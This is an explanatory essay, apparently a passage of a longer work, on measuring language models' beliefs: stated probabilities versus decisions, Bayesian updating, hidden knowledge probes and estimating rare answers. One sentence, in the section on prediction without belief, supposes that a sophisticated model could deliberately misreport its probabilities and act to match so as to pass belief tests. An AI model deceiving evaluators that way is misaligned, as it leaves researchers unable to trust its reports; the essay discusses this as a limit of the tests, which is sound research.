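If a doctor puts the risk of heart disease at 30% for each of a hundred patients but treats exactly the thirty who turn out to be ill, the doctor evidently knows more than the 30% conveys. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this idea. If a stated probability is the belief behind a decision, then once we know the probability, the decision shouldn't help us predict who is ill.

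They applied the test to four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason extensively and the other minimally. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, for 200 cases in each task, with five repetitions. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

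All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the test. Rescaling the stated probabilities to improve their calibration didn't help. The size of the failure varied. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the other three models. In half of the combinations, the reduction wasn't clearly above zero.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises, without assuming how much the model values each outcome. The decisions clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six, the results were compatible with no change at some point, and in one, Llama on fever, the decisions moved the wrong way. The stated probabilities seem to be imperfect but useful summaries of what guides the decisions. This broadly agrees with *Beliefs and Behavior in Language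 Models*, a later paper that shares an author.

The same study shows that probabilities can guide decisions without being consistent with each other. A patient's risk before a test should equal the average of the risks after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The models' stated probabilities typically broke this rule by much more than those of a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't always do well on this one. A model could have this kind of incoherence without the kind that the negation test detects, or the reverse.

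### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, report a much wider gap between confidence and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, they measured each model's confidence in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and asked it to bet in line with its own estimate. If the model's estimate is 70% and the market's is 50%, the model should bet on "yes".

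Each model's bets matched its confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the opposite side in a majority of cases. This held for both measures of confidence, the models' stated probabilities and the probabilities of the tokens "T" and "F". Yet every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side in a practice round about a fair coin, so nearly all of them could do the task in principle.

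Part of the gap may come from the set-up. A model saw the market's probability only when it was betting, and a sensible forecaster would take that probability into account. But moving from 70% towards a market at 50% should make the bet smaller, not reverse it. The betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate, which could differ from its earlier one. If the earlier estimate was close to the market's, a small difference would be enough to change which side the model bet on. But random differences alone probably wouldn't put a model on the wrong side more than half the time, so its answers to the two prompts seem to differ systematically, perhaps because it tends to bet on one side of the market.

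In a second experiment, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Most searched less often when their confidence was higher, but the relationship was only moderate. For Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities, it was close to zero.

These findings conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they first appear to. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet for the measured confidence. Smolin and Wilder fitted a threshold and slope for each prompt, so a model that always demands very favourable odds before betting would fail the first test but could still do well on the second. The studies also used different models, and GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer than GPT-4o. Even so, the betting results give reason to doubt that a model that states 70% confidence will act on that number.

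Calibration was only weakly related to consistency of action, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the seven models. Pal and colleagues think two explanations are partly right. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the state that guides the model's actions, and the model may have no fixed confidence to measure.

### How beliefs respond to evidence

A credence should also change correctly in response to evidence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that Ladoga is deeper, then reads a report that is twice as likely to exist if Ladoga is deeper as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the odds should double from 1.5 to 3, which gives a credence of 0.75.

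Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' theorem, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks, so a model's beliefs can be incoherent and still useful. The researchers infer from these results that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately, since correct reasoning from a wrong starting point can end further from the truth.

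Stated probabilities at least tend to move in the right direction when a model gets new evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a situation, a hypothesis about it, and a new sentence that strengthened or weakened the hypothesis. Across fifteen set-ups, with models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stated probability moved 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction on average. But stated probabilities, like answer distributions, also depend partly on how the question is asked. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, answers at the ends of the scale became less common in every set-up, by 7 to 39 percentage points.

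Two studies are more directly relevant to splits because they looked at the probabilities from which models sample their text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) covers five families of base models. Larger models' updates followed the theorem more closely, with a correlation of 0.906 between agreement and the logarithm of model size.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses exact answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The model answers the same question again and again, with its earlier answers in view. If its probabilities are coherent forecasts, they may rise or fall after each answer, but they shouldn't be expected to move in either direction on average. Take a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, and would raise this to 0.85 after one "yes". To be coherent, it must lower it to 0.225 after one "no", because

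0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.225 = 0.60

A fixed mixture of speakers, each with a steady tendency to say "yes", would meet this condition exactly. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that the models' probabilities drifted early in the sequence, which violates the condition. Repeating a question can therefore shift the answer distribution without any new evidence about the lakes, which is a good reason to count answers from separate conversations.

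### Does counting answers predict behaviour better than asking?

Most of the evidence about decisions concerns stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues measured belief only by stated probabilities, and Smolin and Wilder combined them with single decisions. The exception is a third experiment by Pal and colleagues, which measured confidence by counting answers. They sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1 and took the share that agreed with the answer at temperature 0. Then they told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. A model that acts on its confidence should keep its answer more often when its confidence is higher.

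They did this with three open models and four sets of questions, on code, facts, graduate-level science and school arithmetic. For comparison, they also asked the model whether its answer was true and read off the probability of "T". A score of 1 means that the model stuck to its answers more often at every step up in confidence, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse:

| Model | Frequency over 100 runs | Probability of the token "T" |
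|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The sampled frequency was the better predictor for two of the three models and the more stable one overall, but its score varied widely by subject. Averaged over the models, it scored about 0.90 on code and 0.87 on arithmetic, compared with 0.39 on facts and 0.30 on science. The factual questions are the most similar to the lake question, so the high overall average somewhat overstates how well the sampled frequency predicts in cases like that one.

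Frequency might also predict whether the model sticks with an answer even if it doesn't measure degree of belief. If the model ignored the challenge and just answered again from the same distribution, it would repeat an answer with a 95% share more often than one with a 60% share. Bets and searches are better tests because they aren't further draws from the same set of answers, but the researchers didn't compare them with sampled frequencies.

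Pal and colleagues report an average consistency with action of 0.61 for confidence measured by sampling and 0.36 for stated probability, although the two were almost equally well calibrated. These averages don't show that counting answers is a better way to predict what a model will do, because the sampling figure comes only from the challenge experiment with the three open models, while the figure for stated probability comes from betting and searching with all seven.

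In two other studies, a model's stated probabilities were less informative than other measures. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) reports that on unfamiliar questions, confidence based on token probabilities fell very low, while ChatGPT and a related model remained overconfident in words. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in the early rounds of a repeated game, changes in models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than changes in their stated beliefs did, but both got worse as play went on.

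Stated probabilities also vary between runs. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that a model's repeated judgments of the same event varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale, and least when it was near 0 or 1. People show the same pattern. Judgments would vary this way if each came from a few imagined outcomes, as in Icard's theory of human belief, because the variance of a proportion p in n samples is p(1 − p) ÷ n, which is largest at p = 0.5. But the pattern isn't strong evidence for that theory, because numbers near the ends of a scale have less room to vary.

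### The belief of a model and the belief of a run

If stated probabilities vary between runs, the belief could be in the weights, or each run could have its own. Smolin and Wilder investigated this by *branching*. They took 30 cases from each domain and sampled five chains of thought per case from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, asking the model to reason about how likely something was without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five separate times after each chain, which gave 25 stated probabilities per case.

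About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which chain of thought preceded the answer. The other half appeared even among answers that followed identical reasoning. So when the model's reasoning in one run leads towards suspecting a player, it tends to report a higher probability than in other runs, but the number is still partly random.

Next, they sampled 20 chains per case and put all sixteen prompts to separate copies of each chain. Responses that followed the same chain generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different chains, sometimes much better, but responses from a different chain were usually still informative. The degree of belief seems to be partly a property of the network and partly a property of the run.

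This changes what a split can mean for a model that reasons before answering. Suppose that 60% of chains leave the model with a credence of 0.6 in Ladoga and 40% leave it with 0.4. With a steep slope of b = 10, it will say "yes" in about 60% of runs, and its average credence will be 0.52. If the chains instead leave it with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, it will also say "yes" in about 60% of runs, but its average credence will be 0.58. The yes-or-no answers don't distinguish the two cases, but the probabilities the model states in each run might.

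Philosophers differ on which entity holds a language model's beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that the language models we talk to have *quasi-beliefs*, a term that leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs. He attributes them to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, a hundred conversations about the lakes involve a hundred quasi-believers.

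That alone wouldn't turn a split into a disagreement, because conversations that contain the same text would have the same quasi-beliefs. Quasi-believers can disagree before answering only if they have reasoned differently, and the branching experiment indicates that they often do.

One objection is that a conversation is too scattered to believe anything, since a provider may use several copies of the model on different machines to continue it. Keeling and Street (2026), in a later article on the characters that models simulate, discuss Jonathan Birch's version of this argument. He holds that such distributed processing rules out a continuous mind that we could identify with the character. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains Chalmers's position by comparing the conversation to an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart while different computers keep track of it. The comparison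 shows that something can persist across machines, but a shopping cart has no beliefs, so it doesn't show that a conversation has them.

Some results do favour the single conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) examines whether models' beliefs follow three rules: the probabilities of competing possibilities add up to 1, a broader claim is never less likely than a narrower one it includes, and equivalent descriptions get the same probability. It reports that beliefs elicited in separate conversations often violated these rules, while stronger models' beliefs were mostly coherent within one dialogue. But within a dialogue the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit. The branching experiment avoids this problem because the copies share their reasoning and never see each other's answers.

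### Prediction without belief

Interpretationists hold that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. If that is right, the strongest models have degrees of belief about kidney disease and werewolves, at least approximately.

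Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all the predictions and still deny that they are evidence of belief. An insurance company can predict a driver's claims from a single risk score without supposing that the score exists in the driver's head. Similarly, researchers calculate z from a model's responses, and its usefulness to them doesn't show that the network computes or uses anything like it.

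The sixteen responses might agree because the cases differ, even if no single state lies behind them. If sixteen separate programs were each trained to answer one of the prompts about kidney patients, all of them would respond more strongly to a profile of an elderly patient with diabetes than to one of a healthy young adult. A single number for each patient would predict their responses quite well, although the programs shared no belief.

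The branching experiment partly answers this objection. It compares runs on the same case, so differences between patients can't explain why responses that follow the same chain resemble each other more than responses that follow different chains. But responses that follow the same chain also share a page of written reasoning. Sixteen separate programs reading that page might also agree, so the resemblance could come from the text rather than from a state of the network.

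Every run of the lake question has the same prompt, so we can't appeal to differences between cases. High concordance across 500 patients shows that the model's responses track differences between patients, but it doesn't show whether the model's 60% on a single question tracks anything. Researchers could study this by running many such questions repeatedly and checking whether the frequencies predict bets made in other conversations.

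Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both of their decision tests exactly when its choices are indistinguishable from those of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated probability. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the reported belief than to proving it. A sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its probabilities, choose actions to match, and still pass.

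## What a rare contradicting answer signifies

Suppose the model answers the lake question with "yes" 99 times and "no" once. The single "no" might be an accident, or it might be a sign of doubt that the other answers don't show. To decide, we need to know what produced the "no" and have a better estimate of how often it occurs.

### How much one "no" in a hundred tells us

The standard error we used for the 60/40 split doesn't work for rare answers. For one "no" in 100 runs, it is about one percentage point, so the usual 95% interval of two standard errors either side runs from −1% to 3%, which includes impossible negative rates. If no run produces a "no", the interval has zero width, even though 100 runs can't rule out a rare "no". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using this method for samples smaller than a few hundred in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

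The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids both problems. It leaves out a rate only if the observed count would be surprisingly high or low at that rate. For one "no" in 100 runs, its two ends are the solutions of

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.03%

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 5.4%

So the model might say "no" anywhere from once in 4,000 runs to once in 18. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to repeated runs of one fixed prompt. Bowyer and colleagues consider it a little too wide and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that here runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

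A model that answers "yes" a hundred times in a row may still sometimes answer "no". If it says "no" 3% of the time, about one in twenty tests of a hundred runs will contain only "yes" answers. This is the basis of the rule of thumb that an event not seen in n runs may still have a rate of up to about 3/n. If the rate is 1%, a "no" will appear in only 63% of such tests, so two people who run the same test on the same model may disagree about whether it ever says "no".

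We will also overestimate how often a model says "no" if we select questions because they produced one. Suppose a researcher runs a thousand questions a hundred times each, and on every question the model has a 0.1% chance of contradicting its usual answer in each run. About 95 questions will show at least one contradiction. Anyone who looked only at those 95 would estimate the rate at about 1%, ten times too high. Running the selected questions again and counting only the new answers corrects this.

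How often a rare answer appears also depends heavily on the sampling settings. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the kind of output they were looking for never appeared at temperature 0.7 but appeared four times at temperature 1. If a model answers immediately and says "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time at temperature 1, it will say "no" about 0.14% of the time at 0.7, or about once in 700 runs.

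### A small credence

The simplest reading is that the model has a credence of about 0.01 that Ladoga isn't deeper, and so answers "no" about 1% of the time. Calibration theory gives some support to this reading for base models that answer without reasoning. If the answers a model gives 99% of the time are right in 99% of cases, then on yes-or-no questions the rare answer must be right in the other 1%.

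When there are more than two possible answers, a model's top answer can be calibrated without its rare answers being calibrated. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. For the top answer to be calibrated, it only has to be right on 90% of such questions. One of the ten rare answers might be right on all the rest, or the right answer might be one that the model never gives. So we can't read a 1% share as a 1% chance of being right.

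In a post-trained model, the credence behind a rare "no" could be much larger than 0.01. With the slope of 10 that we used earlier for a model that nearly always acts on its leaning, a credence of 0.61 in Ladoga is enough to produce "yes" 99% of the time. The rare "no" would then come from a model whose credence against Ladoga is 0.39.

Bets could help separate these cases if the odds are long. Someone with a credence of 0.01 in Onega should accept a bet that wins 200 points if Onega is deeper and loses one otherwise, while someone with a credence of 0.001 should decline it. A model with a credence of 0.39 should accept even a bet that wins two points and loses one. If the model declines all of these bets in nearly every run, the "no" probably didn't express a credence.

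### Probability left over from training

Training with log loss encourages a base model to keep a little probability on every token, in case that token comes next. Developers often train the model on each text only once, so every step brings new text in which an unlikely token may appear.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

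P(token) = λ × P\*(token) + (1 − λ) × Q(token)

Here P\* is the true distribution of text, in which many tokens have probability zero, and Q is a *smoothing distribution* that gives every token in the vocabulary nearly the same probability. The weight λ on P\* is close to 1. They give 0.8 as an example of its lower limit, which leaves Q a weight of at most 0.2.

If "no" were a token that never follows the lake question in real text, all its probability would have to come from Q. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about

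0.2 ÷ 50,000 = 0.000004

Under this explanation, we would expect one such "no" in 250,000 runs, so a rate of 1% is 2,500 times too high. Hewitt and colleagues similarly conclude that any token with a probability above a small threshold must belong to the true distribution. They use this to criticise top-p sampling, which can discard such tokens.

The mixture is an idealisation, however, and its weakest assumption here is that Q is nearly uniform. A network that has learned that questions like this one get a "yes" or a "no" might put most of its spare probability on those two words. Then "no" could reach 1% even if nothing in the network favoured Onega.

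We can check for this with questions that nobody would dispute, such as whether the Pacific Ocean is larger than Lake Ladoga. If the model also answers "no" to these in about 1% of runs, the "no" has little to do with the lakes. If it always answers "yes" to them over several thousand runs, something about the lake question must be making the difference. The wording of the rare answer may also help. Hewitt and colleagues mixed a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four with a uniform distribution, and its text turned to gibberish once it had drawn a word that didn't belong. A large network recovers more easily, but a fluent "No, Onega is deeper" followed by a reason doesn't look like the result of a random token.

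### Slips in a long answer

Very small probabilities matter more when an answer is long, because every token is another chance for something to go wrong. If each token has a chance e of being a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, then

share of answers with at least one mistake = 1 − (1 − e)^n

for an answer of n tokens. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per token, about 2% of 200-token answers contain a mistake. For a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens the figure is 18%. Many mistakes do no harm, and a model that reasons may notice one and correct it. But if half of the affected 200-token answers ended in the wrong conclusion, the model would say "no" in 1% of runs while everything else it wrote pointed to "yes".

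The next step is to read the whole rare run. If it lists a greater depth in metres for Ladoga but then concludes that Onega is deeper, it contains a slip. If it lists a greater depth for Onega from the start, the mistake either came before the conclusion or wasn't a slip.

We can locate the turning point more precisely by sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) defines a useful quantity for this, the probability that a partial text will lead to the rare outcome. In our example, it is 0.01 before the model has written anything and 1 once the model has committed to "no". To estimate it in between, we cut off the rare run at several points and have the model continue each partial text fifty times. If nearly all continuations from before one unlikely token end in "yes", and nearly all from after it end in "no", that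 token was probably a slip.

Lowering the temperature can also help show whether a rare "no" comes from a single choice between two words or from accumulated slips. At 0.7, a 1% "no" from a single choice becomes about seven times rarer. Tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 become about fifty times rarer, so accumulated slips should disappear much faster. The test takes tens of thousands of runs because both rates are then well below 1%.

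### Another speaker or line of reasoning

If instead nine out of ten continuations after an opening paragraph about glaciers end in "no", then the run had an unusual opening that normally leads to that answer. A base model imitating a speaker who is sure of Onega would produce much the same pattern, and so would an unusual reading of the question.

One run can't establish such a pattern. At a rate of 1%, we need about 3,000 runs to collect thirty "no" answers and see whether they tend to begin alike. We should also compare them with the "yes" runs. If glaciers come up in 28 of the thirty "no" runs and in 1% of the "yes" runs, the topic is probably responsible for the "no" answers. The topic isn't responsible if glaciers come up equally often in both.

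Asking copies of the thirty runs other questions, as in the test for compartments, would then help to show whether these runs had reached a different view or only gone wrong at the last step. If a model's provider hides the chain of thought, outsiders can't do either test properly and have to rely on the final text.

### Knowledge that rarely surfaces

So far the rare answer has been wrong, but it can also be right. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" 99 times and "Canberra" once. It may be that the model has learned the correct answer but usually fails to give it.

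A rare right answer is better evidence of knowledge when there are more possible wrong answers. On a yes/no question, any change from the wrong answer gives the right one. A model that usually names Sydney as Australia's capital could name hundreds of other cities instead, so an occasional "Canberra" is stronger evidence that it knows the answer. It could still be a lucky guess, because a model that knows only that the capital isn't Sydney might sometimes name each of the larger cities.

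Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure how much language models know beyond what they write. They define knowledge by ranking. Take all pairs of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer to a question, and a method that uses the model to score answers. Then

knowledge = number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ number of pairs

A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, which they count as perfect knowledge. *External* scoring methods use only the model's token probabilities, either the probability of writing the answer or the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. *Internal* methods can also use the network's intermediate calculations. If an internal method ranks answers better than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

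They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it hadn't come up. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The internal method was a probe trained on separate questions.

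The probe ranked answers better than any external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also requires that no other wording of the correct answer appeared and that the correct answer's calculated probability was below 1%.

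In one of their examples, an answer has a probability of almost exactly 1%. They asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
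| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Someone who counted answers would see "BMW" most of the time and "Volvo" about once in eighty runs, and would conclude the model was nearly sure of BMW. The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but asking the model to judge each answer wouldn't have settled the matter, because the model gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being true.

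The 9% is more impressive the more wrong answers the correct one had to be ranked above. A random ranking would put the correct answer first 10% of the time among ten candidates and 1% of the time among a hundred. The probe might also have learned what correct answers to such questions tend to look like. Gekhman and colleagues reply that, without knowing the fact, it is much harder to rank all the answers to one question than to sort single statements into true and false. Their training data should also, if anything, have made the result less likely. The correct examples were answers the model gave at temperature zero, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have given low ranks to answers the model never wrote.

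Even if the model contains the information, it may not amount to a belief. A model that keeps answering "BMW" doesn't reveal a belief in Volvo under Hofweber and colleagues' definition, and the information doesn't guide what the model writes. The information comes closer to being a belief if the model uses it for something else, such as judging answers someone shows it.

### Evidence from behaviour

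*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden knowledge without probes, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model usually answered four different questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. So if a model answers "Canberra" in one run in a hundred without reasoning but in most runs with it, hidden knowledge is a good explanation, although the model might also have worked the answer out from other facts.

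When a model answers wrongly, the error often lies in the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly and began each answer with the first token of the correct one. Among English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Part of the effect must come from the hint itself, since the start of a name narrows down the possible answers. So they compared correct starts with incorrect ones of the same kind that the model had considered equally likely. The models continued the correct starts more confidently, though they rarely produced those starts unaided.

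This suggests two tests for a rare answer. We can start some runs with the first token of "Canberra" and others with the first token of an equally rare wrong answer, then compare how confidently the model continues. We can also ask in new conversations whether each answer is true. If we show the answers together, we should try both orders. A model that knows the fact should tend to pick Canberra, one that was guessing should have no preference, and one that slipped should stick with its usual answer. Neither test works well for a bare "yes" or "no", because the first token is the whole answer.

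In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers to each question from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models by rewarding correct answers to other questions, excluding any that concerned the same facts. Among questions that the original models got wrong at temperature zero, the trained models correctly answered about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and about 84% of those whose right answer had appeared in at least 65. This suggests that the original models already gave some right answers a low probability, and that training on unrelated facts made them the models' most likely answers.

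Even where the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples, the trained models gave it in 6–13% of cases. Yang and colleagues infer that some of these facts were deeply suppressed rather than missing. Some may have been less deeply suppressed, since a model that gives the right answer about 2% of the time can still produce none in 128 samples. The researchers considered one or two right answers in 128 hard to distinguish from sampling noise, and left such questions out of one of their training comparisons. The same caution applies to a single "Canberra" in a hundred answers.

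### Estimating rare rates with fewer runs

Several of these tests need a good estimate of a small rate, and getting one by counting takes many samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that when an outcome is much rarer than one in n, the count after n samples is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Wu and Hilton varied the prompt and kept the temperature at zero, so their rare outputs came from unusual inputs. More recent work adapts the same ideas to repeated runs of one prompt.

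The main idea is *importance sampling*. Instead of running the original model, we run an altered version that gives the rare answer often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of (1 if the answer is the rare one, otherwise 0) × P(text in the original model) ÷ P(text in the altered model)

Suppose the original model answers "no" once in 10,000 runs and the altered one does so half the time. Each "no" from the altered model then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 runs end in "no", the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. The original model would have about a 95% chance of never answering "no" in 500 runs. Real answers are longer than one word, so the correction varies between texts and the estimate is less precise, especially if the altered model writes texts that the original would almost never write.

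In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model by adjusting its internal activity, then mix the altered model with the original to keep the two close. They matched the estimates from plain counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They start many answers at once, pause at intervals, make extra copies of the partial answers that look most likely to lead to the rare outcome, and drop some of the others. Each partial answer has a weight, which is divided among its copies. If one with weight 0.01 is split into ten copies, each copy gets 0.001, and a "no" from one of them adds only 0.001 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the choice of promising answers is poor, but a good choice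 makes it more precise. Nazeri and colleagues use a third approach. They search for texts that contain the rare outcome and add up their exact probabilities, which gives a minimum for the true rate.

All three methods need access to the network or its token probabilities, so an outsider can't apply them to most commercial chatbots. They produce many examples of the rare answer, so someone can read thirty of them without paying for 3,000 runs. But examples from an altered model may contain reasons that the original would rarely give, so we should focus mostly on those with large corrections.

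Even a precise estimate of how often a model gives a contradicting answer is not a measure of its credence in that answer. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the rate of a rare output by several orders of magnitude. They studied outputs that developers had trained models to avoid, so factual answers may behave differently. If factual answers behave the same way, the rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording and is weak evidence of what the model believes.

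### Rare answers in use

A rare answer can cause trouble whether or not it reveals a belief. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages sent to ChatGPT each day, so an output with a probability of one in a million could still occur thousands of times a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect outputs that developers never saw in testing to become prominent once a model is widely used. If 10,000 people a day asked the lake question and the model answered "no" 1% of the time, it would misinform about a hundred of them, whether the "no" came from a slip or from a small doubt.

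The same arithmetic applies to a program that uses a model for many decisions in a row. If a task involves a hundred yes/no judgments and each goes wrong 1% of the time, at least one will go wrong in 63% of tasks.

A rare wrong answer is easy to correct. Taking the majority of three separate runs reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%. But for the model that says "Canberra" once in a hundred runs, the same vote would make the right answer about thirty times rarer. Yang and colleagues found that a majority vote over 32 answers improved factual accuracy only slightly, while training that made the rare right answers common improved it a great deal.
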